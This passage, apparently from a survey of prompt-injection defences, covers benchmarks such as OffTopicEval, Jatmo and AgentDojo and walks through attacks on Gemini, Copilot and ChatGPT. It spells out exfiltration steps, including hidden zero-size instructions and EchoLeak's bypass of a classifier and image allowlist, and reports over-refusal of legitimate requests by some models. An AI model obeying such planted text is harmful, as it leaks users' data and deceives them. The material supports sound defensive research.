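In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well such instructions work. They set up 21 single-purpose chatbots, including a bank helper, a human-resources helper and a medical scheduler, by giving a general model a different system prompt for each. The prompts were more careful than many real ones. Each listed what the bot should and should not do, gave rules for resisting manipulation, provided a stock reply for off-topic requests, and included examples.

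The researchers sent every bot 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions on unrelated subjects. They then had a Llama model rewrite each question to look like part of the bot's normal work while still asking the same thing. For example, a chemistry question might reach the human-resources bot inside a story about a staff training quiz. They also sent each bot 50 questions it was supposed to answer. The table gives results in English for eight of the models.

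| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
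| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-5 refused nearly every plain question but answered more than a third of the disguised ones. GPT-4o mini refused most disguised questions but also refused to help more than a third of legitimate customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three measures.

Even the good results probably overstate how well the models keep to their task. The Llama model rewrote the questions by a fixed procedure, whereas a real attacker can see what failed and try something else. When Lei and colleagues disguised a request further, using a method they did not publish, they got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question outside the bot's job.

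Models were also more likely to answer off-topic questions after they had answered one. In a test with the human-resources bot, the researchers first gave each model a disguised question that it had previously answered, then continued the conversation. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6 to 53.0 percent for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9 to 2.8 percent for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused nearly all plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9 to 29.2 percent. Starting a new conversation for each request would prevent this, and code outside the model can enforce that limit.

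Adding a reminder after the user's message, telling the model to return to its system prompt, made some models much better at refusing disguised off-topic questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate rose from 4.2 to 85.4 percent, and it still accepted 98.3 percent of on-topic questions. GPT-5's refusal rate rose by only 10 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 37.3 to 93.8 percent, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 96.7 to 56.6 percent, which would make it too unreliable for a customer-service bot. Developers therefore need to test the reminder on the model they use, and again whenever they change models.

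Reasoning before answering also had unpredictable effects. Lei and colleagues concluded that it made models more likely to accept off-topic requests, perhaps because a chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to justify an answer. With reasoning, the refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 17.5 to 3.9 percent in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, but rose from 24.0 to 93.1 percent in the 30-billion version.

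A bank's chatbot does the bank no harm just by answering an exam question. Lei and colleagues argue that a bot that breaks a harmless rule has lost control and may break a serious one too. That is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test whether the models that strayed most were also the most likely to reveal customer data or promise a false refund. The models in the table are also more than a year old. Still, the scores show that the same kind of prompt can limit one model fairly strongly and another almost not at all.

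### Jatmo: a model that learned only one task

A model can break its system prompt because its makers trained it to follow instructions in general, in a stage called instruction tuning. Before that stage it is a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) skipped instruction tuning, on the reasoning that a model that never learned to follow instructions would ignore those an attacker planted.

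An ordinary application sends the model a prompt P, such as "summarise these reviews", followed by the data D, in this case the reviews. Anyone who writes a review can put a rival instruction in D. Jatmo, which stands for "jack of all trades, master of one", replaces the general model with one that receives only D. The developer makes it in three steps:

1. Collect typical inputs for the task, such as several hundred sets of product reviews.
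2. Send each input, with the prompt, to an ordinary instruction-following model, and save its answer. This "teacher" can itself fall for planted instructions, so the inputs must come from a source the developer trusts.
3. Fine-tune a base model on the pairs of inputs and answers, leaving out the prompt.

The model was trained on hundreds of sets of reviews, each followed by a summary, so when it receives new reviews it continues with a summary. If the developer has no inputs, Jatmo can use GPT-4 to generate them. With one real example and 800 generated ones, the models reached about 96 percent of the teacher model's quality.

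Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and OpenAI's davinci-002 as the base model. They tested seven tasks: summarising code, product reviews and news, translating English into French, judging whether a film review was positive, detecting toxic comments, and rating how similar two sentences were. No task needed more than 400 training examples. For the attacks, they took 10 planted instructions from a public hacking competition and wrote three more for each task. They put each one at the start, middle or end of the input. The attacker's goal was to make the model output only "HACKED".

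The most effective injected instruction for each task worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo an average of 97 percent of the time when placed at the start or end of the input, and 67 percent of the time when placed in the middle. Against the Jatmo models, no instruction worked more than 2 percent of the time on any task, and none worked at all on five of the seven tasks. Their output quality was within 2 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but GPT-3.5-Turbo itself graded the summaries and translations, and the Jatmo models had been trained on its answers.

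The strict definition of a successful attack helped the defence a little, because a model that printed "HACKED" and then wrote a proper summary counted as safe. Piet and colleagues checked 3,900 news summaries by hand and found only four such partial successes.

Jatmo's main drawback is that every prompt needs its own model. That is reasonable for a company that summarises millions of reviews in the same way, but impossible for a chatbot, where each question is new. Jatmo also needs a base model that the developer can fine-tune. Piet and colleagues urged companies to keep offering these, but OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, so a developer would probably have to use an open-weight model. False data can also still mislead a Jatmo model. If a competitor posts ten false reviews calling a blender dangerous, the summary will call it dangerous, even though the reviews contain no planted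 instruction.

### A harder test of Jatmo

Piet and colleagues invited others to try stronger attacks. Suri and McCrae (2025) did so in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, using an adapted version of HouYi, a tool that combines and varies planted instructions to find ones that work. They trained three open base models on 1,500 examples to summarise sets of three beauty-product reviews. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same examples. They then attacked each model with 72 inputs that told it to add the word "pwned" to its answer and 72 that asked for the current date.

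| Model | Summary quality (overlap with reference, 0 to 1) | Added "pwned" | Gave the date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, Jatmo method | 0.29 | 13.8% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Jatmo method | 0.33 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Jatmo method | 0.43 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Jatmo models were still far safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but attacks on them succeeded many times more often than in 2023, when the success rates were near zero. Part of the increase comes from the scoring, since a model that wrote a good summary and added "pwned" now counted as hijacked. The base models were also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger attack.

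Suri and McCrae also found a flaw in the idea behind Jatmo. A base model is trained on millions of web pages, including programming forums and how-to guides, where one person asks for something and another supplies it. It therefore picks up some tendency to follow words like "append" and "ignore" even without instruction tuning. Words such as "python" sometimes made the models write code instead of a summary, and instructions partly in other languages also worked.

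The Jatmo paper concludes that better summarisers are easier to hijack. The four models do fall in that order, but four are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-3.5-Turbo shouldn't count towards it. Unlike the others, it had been instruction-tuned, and its quality score was raised because GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries. The smallest and largest of the three Jatmo models were hijacked at almost the same rate.

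Some of the Jatmo researchers have since moved away from single-task models. *StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, separates the developer's prompt from outside data so that one model can serve many prompts. They presented it alongside a second method, SecAlign, in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025). Using one model for many prompts removes Jatmo's main drawback, but the model keeps its general abilities, and whoever controls the prompt can use all of them.

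### Nested least-privilege networks

A system prompt leaves a model's abilities in place, and Jatmo requires a new model for each job. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn one model's abilities up or down for each request. It defines privilege as the set of internal calculations a model can carry out while it answers.

Much of a language model consists of matrices that each turn one list of numbers into another. In a nested least-privilege network, the developer replaces a matrix W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only part of that product. A setting called g controls how much:

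W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Here B₁ is the first column of B, A₁ is the first row of A, and so on. Multiplying a column by a row gives a full-sized matrix, so W(g) always has the same shape as W and fits into the model in the same place. Suppose the columns of B are (2, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| Setting | Rows of W(g) | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
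|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | (2, 2) and (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| g = 2 | (2, 3) and (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

When g is 2, the matrix gives different outputs for the two inputs. When g is 1, both inputs give (2, 1), and every other input gives some multiple of it. No later step can determine from this output which of the two inputs produced it, however the caller words the request. The networks are "nested" because raising g only adds possible outputs. In a full model, information can also bypass a matrix, so reducing one matrix doesn't necessarily remove an ability.

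An existing model needs further training before a developer can cut it down this way. When Rauba and colleagues split the matrices of two small models and dropped terms without that training, the models' ability to predict text collapsed. They therefore trained the split matrices on general text, optimising the model at every step at both the full setting and a randomly chosen lower one. After that, performance declined gradually as g fell.

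### Choosing the smallest setting that works

The remaining problem is to choose g for each request. Rauba and colleagues state the goal as

minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

where x is a request, g(x) is the setting chosen for it, y is the model's answer, r is the answer's score between 0 and 1, and E means the average over all requests. The developer picks the required average score, u₀, and looks for the rule that meets it with the lowest average g. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests need a setting of 100 and the other 10 need 1,000. Running everything at 1,000 would meet the target, but choosing the right setting for each request would bring the average down to 190.

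They tried several rules on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets was balanced, meaning that each opening bracket had a matching closing one. The table averages the results over accuracy targets of 80, 90 and 95 percent.

| Rule for choosing g | Accuracy | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 99% | 2,048 |
| Always the minimum | 87% | 128 |
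| One fixed value, chosen in advance | 91% | 469 |
| Start low and rise step by step while the model is unsure | 90% | 240 |
| Start low and jump to the maximum if the model is unsure | 90% | 315 |

Raising g step by step works as a way to ration computation. It gave nearly the same accuracy as the fixed value with about half the average g, though the model had to process uncertain cases several times.

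As a security measure, these rules are flawed because they give more privilege to harder requests, whether or not the caller should have it. A difficult question about making a nerve agent would raise g just as a difficult set of brackets does. Rauba and colleagues suggest that a real system could also consider who the user is and how risky the request looks, but their experiments used only the request. A system that judged risk would need a classifier or an identity check, and would inherit that component's mistakes.

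The average of g is also a poor measure of what a model can do. With g at 128 out of 2,048, Llama-3.2-1B scored at least 96 percent on all three of the study's test tasks. An operator could report a 94 percent cut in the model's privilege when its ability on those tasks had hardly changed.

### Removing chemistry and leaving physics

In the experiments closest to a security use, Rauba and colleagues tried to remove one subject from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They lowered g in one part of the network at a time and tested the model on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most changes made little difference, but a few hurt the model's performance in some subjects much more than in others.

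They then searched for combinations of changes that would lower the scores in chosen subjects, penalising any combination that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point. One combination suppressed chemistry and another suppressed both chemistry and biology, and they reported no loss in the other subjects. The weights stay the same, so the developer can reverse the change by restoring g.

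Exam chemistry is a crude stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A provider worried about chemical weapons would still want to help a student balance an equation, and the experiment didn't try to separate dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. It also doesn't show whether chemistry knowledge is as easy to isolate in a model hundreds of times larger.

The researchers also tested whether a lower g removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to write a poem about the moon instead of answering the bracket questions. At high settings of g, the model gave few correct answers, as instructed, but a simple statistical tool called a linear probe could still read the correct answer from the numbers in the model's last layer. At settings of 64 or below, the probe did little better than chance. The low setting therefore seemed to have removed the answer itself, whereas the instruction had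 only kept it out of the text, as a dealership's system prompt does with Python.

This is good evidence for the bracket task. But the low setting had reduced the whole model's capacity, and the model could no longer solve the task when asked normally. The study did not report the same test for chemistry, where only a few parts of the network had changed and the knowledge could remain elsewhere in it.

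Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated queries and clever prompts cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the system raises g. However, their impact statement warns that adaptive prompting or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities, and that the method does not guarantee safety by itself. The warning is the better guide for now. Code outside the model sets g, so a caller can't raise it by prompting the model, but nobody has proved which abilities disappear at a given value. The study also didn't test the suppressed models against an attacker trying to recover their chemistry abilities. The researchers note that a company could use the same control for hidden censorship, or to give some groups of users a worse model without telling them.

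### Whether a summarise-only service is safe from its own caller

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and a service can only summarise, its caller can still give it a harmful document. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* that a model may refuse a dangerous question yet agree to process a dangerous text.

The researchers jailbroke two open models to generate 6,985 harmful documents, and also used 1,000 long harmful answers from an existing dataset. They then asked Meta's Llama 2 to perform ordinary tasks on these texts. The 7-billion-parameter version summarised 34.4 percent of the texts from the existing dataset but translated only 7.7 percent into Chinese. Of the most harmful documents in the researchers' own collection, it summarised 17.4 percent and translated 2.3 percent. The researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance,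 so the figures may include some useless answers.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the gap came from training. Developers had taught models to help with a wide range of tasks, including summarising long articles, but had mainly used short questions to teach them to refuse. In line with this, Llama 2 was usually more willing to process long harmful texts than short ones.

The evidence from Google's Gemini Pro is less clear. When the researchers submitted 100 harmful documents in one long conversation, the model summarised 28 and translated 4. When they started a new conversation for each document, it summarised 42 and translated 39. Most of the gap between the tasks disappeared, and the model completed both more often. The second pair of figures is more relevant to a service that handles each document separately, and it suggests that the choice of task mattered much less than the lack of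 refusals.

Summarising a harmful text could also make a model more likely to perform other tasks on it. Once Llama 2 had summarised a harmful text, it translated the text 32.8 percent of the time on the existing dataset, up from 7.7 percent. This attack needs a second request in the same conversation and a model that will accept a different task. A service that takes one document, returns one summary and keeps neither for later requests would block it.

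These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones such as Opus 5, whose classifiers also check files. A safety test made up of short questions still doesn't measure how a summariser treats a long document, as the study warned.

Training a model for one task could make this problem worse. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that Jatmo protects against planted instructions but not jailbreaks, and it starts from a base model that has never been trained to refuse anything. Unless the developer adds refusals to the training examples, the model would presumably summarise a bomb manual as readily as product reviews. Fu and colleagues found that several open models with little safety training processed almost every harmful document they received.

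A caller who submits a bomb manual already has it, though. A summary may make it shorter and easier to follow, but that adds much less than explaining how to build a bomb to someone who doesn't know. The caller gains more if the service supplies something the document lacks, for example when the caller submits half a set of instructions and asks for the rest. A model limited only by a system prompt telling it to summarise may well comply, as the disguised questions showed. A Jatmo model would be more likely to summarise the half it received.

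## Email assistants that could only read and answer

An email assistant reads messages that anyone can send, so a stranger can give the model instructions without using the product. In 2025 and 2026, researchers demonstrated such attacks on assistants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The attacks did not require tools for sending mail, deleting files or making payments. In some, the assistant displayed a false warning, which did harm only if the reader believed it. In others, the product's display sent private data to the attacker.

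### A false warning in Gemini's summaries

Google's Gemini assistant can summarise emails in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI systems. The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds an instruction in white type of size zero. The recipient sees blank space, but Gemini receives the email's underlying code, which includes the instruction. When the recipient clicks the button for a summary, Gemini adds the attacker's text to the end of it. In the demonstration, this text was a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call.

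The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to detect. The attacker carries out the rest of the attack by phone, for instance by asking the victim for a password. Figueroa rated the risk as moderate because an attacker can send the email in bulk, but each victim still has to request a summary and act on it.

The attack on Gemini exploits the same model flaw as the 2023 retrieval tests, but it is more practical because the victim doesn't have to upload a file. The attacker can send the instruction to anyone whose address they know.

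Researchers first reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked. The National CIO Review's *Invisible AI Prompt Threats Undermining Gmail Security* reported no evidence of real attacks using it and said that Google was rolling out further defences. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reported that Google said it had also updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped Figueroa's demonstration, because it used a phone number.

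These defences can leave users without a summary. Google explains on a help page that when Gemini detects malicious content, it may leave that content out or decline to answer. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not summarise any of them.

### The same attack on Copilot

In early 2026 the security company Permiso tried a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a user can ask for a summary: a button in the Outlook mail program, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in the messaging application Teams.

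Copilot detected the most obvious planted instruction and refused to summarise the email. Permiso then put the instruction at the end of a longer, more natural message. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included traces of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add what the attacker wanted, such as a security alert with a link. Permiso did not publish the number of attempts, so this ranking is not based on measured rates.

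All three interfaces carry the Copilot name, and a user who gets a refusal in one may try another. A restriction in Outlook therefore gives little protection if Teams will summarise the same email without that restriction.

Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told a reporter that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's interface (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). That is plausible, since people have learned to distrust strange emails but have had less practice judging AI summaries. However, Permiso reported no test of how many readers the false alerts would deceive.

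### ChatGPhish

Permiso next showed that the attack did not require an email. *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, describes a user who opens a web page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. An instruction on the page, disguised as a formatting rule, tells the model to add an account notice after the summary. ChatGPT did so, and the notice reported a new device on the user's account and linked to a site the attacker controlled. The attack worked with both a GitHub project's description page and an ordinary web page that Permiso had made. Permiso stressed that the fault was not in Firefox, which only passed the page's content to ChatGPT.

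ChatGPT made links in its answers clickable and loaded images automatically, which allowed two further versions of the attack. In one, the false notice displayed a QR code. A victim who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone, bypassing the desktop browser's warnings about suspicious addresses. In the other, when the browser requested an image, the attacker's server could record the user's IP address, browser type and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. The page's author had fixed the image's address in advance, so the request did not contain the user's conversation or files.

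Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the attack from the details provided. After Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, the submission was classed as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline, which ends on 29 May, does not mention a fix.

Criminals have since tried the general technique. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. The finding shows that attackers think the method is worth trying, but it doesn't show how often it works.

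### What would have stopped the false warnings

Displaying answers as plain text would have prevented much of ChatGPhish. The attacker's link would not have been clickable, and the browser would not have loaded the QR code or the tracking image. Users would also have lost useful pictures and the clickable sources that help them check a summary. Blocking only outside images would have kept sources clickable and stopped both the QR code and the tracking, but the false notice could still have included a clickable link.

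Neither change would have prevented the false warning in Gemini, because a phone number works just as well in plain text. Removing invisible text before the model received the email would have stopped that version of the attack. Code outside the model can remove the text, and users would lose little because they could not see it.

An attacker could evade a filter for invisible text by writing text that is visible but easy to overlook, for example below a long quoted conversation. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported an attack that used no hidden text.

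Figueroa also suggested instructing the model to ignore hidden content, which is a learned restriction, and using a program to check each summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. The program would have caught the demonstration, but it would also flag a summary of a dentist's email that gives a phone number for changing an appointment. It would probably miss a false statement that a meeting had moved to Thursday.

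Removing tools does not solve this problem, because the reader carries out the last step of the attack. A product can reduce the risk by making clear which statements come from the sender, as Figueroa also proposed. "The sender says your password has been compromised" is less likely to mislead than a warning that appears to come from Google. But readers still have to notice the difference, and if they have to read every original message, they gain little from the summaries.

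### How EchoLeak took data from Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak private data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the original account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

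Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant passages from the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. Only employees could use it, so the attacker had to get instructions into the model's input and find a way for the answer to leave the company. The table shows the obstacles and how the researchers who devised the attack got past them.

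| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves only passages relevant to the user's question | A long email had sections on many workplace topics, each containing the instructions |
| A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers | The answer used another notation for links and images, which the filter did not recognise |
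| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | A Teams service on an approved site would fetch an outside address on request |
| Copilot could name the email as a source | The email told its reader never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

The first step worked because retrieval systems usually divide long documents into passages and compare each one with the question. An email about a single topic would match few questions. The researchers' email had sections that were presented as guides to subjects such as employee leave and starting a new job, so questions on any of those subjects could retrieve it. Ravia reported that this was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gave no retrieval rate.

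The planted instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the address of an image. A model's context is everything it receives with a request, which for Copilot included the conversation so far and any files or messages it had retrieved.

Suppose an employee has been discussing a secret merger with Copilot and then asks about parental leave. Copilot retrieves the company's leave policy and a section of the attacker's email. The model answers the question and, following instructions in the email, adds an image whose address contains the merger partner's name. To display the image, the browser sends the address to the Teams service, which requests the image from the attacker's server. The server's records now contain the merger partner's name, and the employee sees at most a broken image.

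Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything in it. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. An earlier version required the victim to click a link. Another used Microsoft's SharePoint service to load the image, but worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

### The display as a network connection

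Copilot had no tool that could send this data to a stranger, but its image display was as useful to the attacker as a tool for sending mail.

Microsoft had anticipated this danger, so it removed links and limited the sites from which the browser could load images. These restrictions were enforced, but they failed because each left a way around it. The list of approved image sources that Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which cover every address under a domain. Microsoft had to trust every service on the approved sites, including one that would fetch a page from anywhere.

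Ravia described the fault as a breach of least privilege, because an email from outside the company could direct how Copilot used the company's internal data. Like the compiler in Hardy's example, Copilot used its own access on behalf of someone who had none. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss thought a lasting fix would require redesigning assistants to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

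### Severity and repair

Security organisations rate the potential severity of flaws on a common scale from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The lower score reflects a severe loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data. Neither score measures how often an attack would succeed.

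Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The work took about five months, which Gruss considered very long for such a flaw. Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found related problems in May and finished the repair that month. Aim published the details on 11 June.

### Which restrictions would have stopped the leak

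Displaying answers as plain text would have stopped the automatic leak, because the browser would not have treated the address as an image. But Copilot's users would have lost pictures and clickable links to the documents behind an answer. The model could still have written the secret into a visible web address, but the user would have had to copy that address into a browser for the secret to leak.

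Blocking all images from outside the product would have been less disruptive and would also have stopped the zero-click version, but not the version with a clickable link. The block would also have to cover services that fetch outside pages on the user's behalf. Routing images through the provider's own server may hide the reader's IP address, but it still delivers any secret in the image's address to the attacker, as the Teams service did.

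The third option is to keep outside mail and private files apart. Copilot could answer from one or the other, but an email from a stranger would never be in the context when it answered a question about internal documents. Reddy and Gujral write that this design would itself prevent EchoLeak. But in their table of defences, they mark a default of using only internal sources as failing to stop the zero-click leak. The argument in the text is more convincing if the separation is strict, because a model that never receives the email cannot follow its instructions. The table is theoretical, since they ran no experiments.

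This separation would prevent some of the assistant's most useful work. For example, to tell a salesperson whether a customer's request fits the company's internal price list, the assistant needs both the customer's email and the list. Reddy and Gujral suggest including outside material only when the user explicitly asks for it. The salesperson could then get an answer, but any such request could also bring a malicious email into the context.

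Email from outside the company can also be private. If an assistant reads all of it together, an attacker could use a malicious email to try to steal a customer's contract offer from another message, even if the assistant cannot access internal files. An attacker who had taken over an employee's account could also send the malicious email from inside the company. Separating outside email from internal data would therefore work better if the assistant's answers were also shown in a display that cannot send data out.

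Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Customers with the default configuration were still exposed, but if that setting worked as described, it would have kept the malicious email out of Copilot's context.

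In a blog post about EchoLeak, Willison called the combination that makes such theft possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Plain-text display and blocked images limit the ways to send data out, and separating outside mail keeps malicious text away from private data.

### Further leaks in 2026

The false alerts that Permiso reported in Copilot could also carry private data. In some tests, the planted instruction made Copilot look up recent Teams messages and put information from them into the alert's link. Clicking the link could send that information to the attacker. Permiso described this as a realistic risk rather than guaranteed theft, because the result depended on permissions and other security controls. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 11 March 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists the flaw's severity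 as 7.1 and records no exploitation.

Another leak, SearchLeak, began with a link instead of an email. The link led to a real Microsoft address with a prompt in it, and Copilot ran the prompt when the victim clicked. The security company Varonis explained on the Cloud Security Alliance website that the browser acted on part of the answer before Microsoft's filter had cleaned it. The attack then used a Bing service to get around the limits on outside sites. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier.

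SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar details and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft called the flaw critical but scored its severity at 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In August, Varonis disclosed another Copilot leak, CoSnitch, which used malicious links and false entries in the assistant's memory. Microsoft also patched CoSnitch, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

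On 3 December 2026 the team that disclosed EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, named ReLeak. Each began with an email the victim did not have to open, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made" since it disclosed EchoLeak.

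Figueroa, Permiso and Ravia did not publish attack success rates, so their findings cannot show whether assistants became harder to mislead between 2025 and 2026. A researcher needs only one successful attack to prove a flaw exists. Once Microsoft changes its servers, outsiders can no longer test how often the attack would have worked on the old version.

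## How much tool restrictions lower attack success in agent benchmarks

Benchmarks can supply the attack success rates missing from those disclosures, because researchers can repeat the same attacks hundreds of times with and without a restriction. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, removing the tools a task didn't need cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths. Finer limits have cut them further, though some also stop agents from completing much legitimate work.

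### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces with working tools and made-up emails, appointments, web pages and bank transactions. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark tests every pairing of the two.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
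|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messaging) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

That makes 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

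The attacker is a content author, who can't change the user's request or the model. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. In the main attack, the attacker disguises this text as an important message from the user, addresses the model by name, and tells it to carry out the attacker's task before the original one.

Suppose a user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May and wants a summary of each. An attacker wants a Facebook security code from the user's inbox and has planted a message in the description of one appointment.

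1. The agent calls the calendar tool, which returns the day's appointments along with the planted message.
2. If the model obeys the message, it searches the mailbox for the code and calls the tool for sending mail.
3. The agent then answers the question about appointments, so the user may notice nothing.
4. The benchmark's code checks the simulated mailbox for a message that sends the code to the attacker. If it finds one, the attack counts as a success.

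AgentDojo measures utility in two ways. The first is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. The second is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack and without harmful side effects. The run above would fail on the second measure even if the summary were perfect. Ordinary code does all the scoring, because planted text that misled the agent might also mislead a model acting as judge.

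A model can have a low attack success rate and still be easy to mislead. The main attack succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time against Cohere's Command R+, but that model also completed only 25.4 percent of the user tasks. It may have tried to follow the planted instructions and failed. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. GPT-4o completed 69.0 percent of the tasks, and the attack succeeded against it 47.7 percent of the time.

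### Choosing the tools before reading anything

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a restriction called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside text, the model sees the user's request and the list of tools and picks the ones it will need. A program then removes the others. For the question about appointments, the filter would keep the calendar tool and remove the email tool, so the agent couldn't send the code.

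The filter depends on a judgement the model makes after seeing only the user's request, so the attacker cannot influence that judgement. Code then enforces it for the rest of the task.

With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5 percent of cases. Without a defence, the paper reports a success rate for the same attack of 47.7 percent in its comparison of models and 57.7 percent in its comparison of attacks, so the filter prevented at least 84 percent of the successes. Utility under attack rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent, presumably because attackers diverted the agent less often. Both utility figures have a margin of error of 3.9 points, so the rise may be partly chance.

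Repeating the user's request after every tool call lowered attack success only to 27.8 percent, but it raised utility under attack to 67.3 percent. This reminder is a learned restriction, and Debenedetti and colleagues thought an attacker could probably defeat it by telling the model to ignore later instructions.

The filter works well on AgentDojo because many user tasks only require reading information, while the attacker usually needs to send or change something. It has two main weaknesses.

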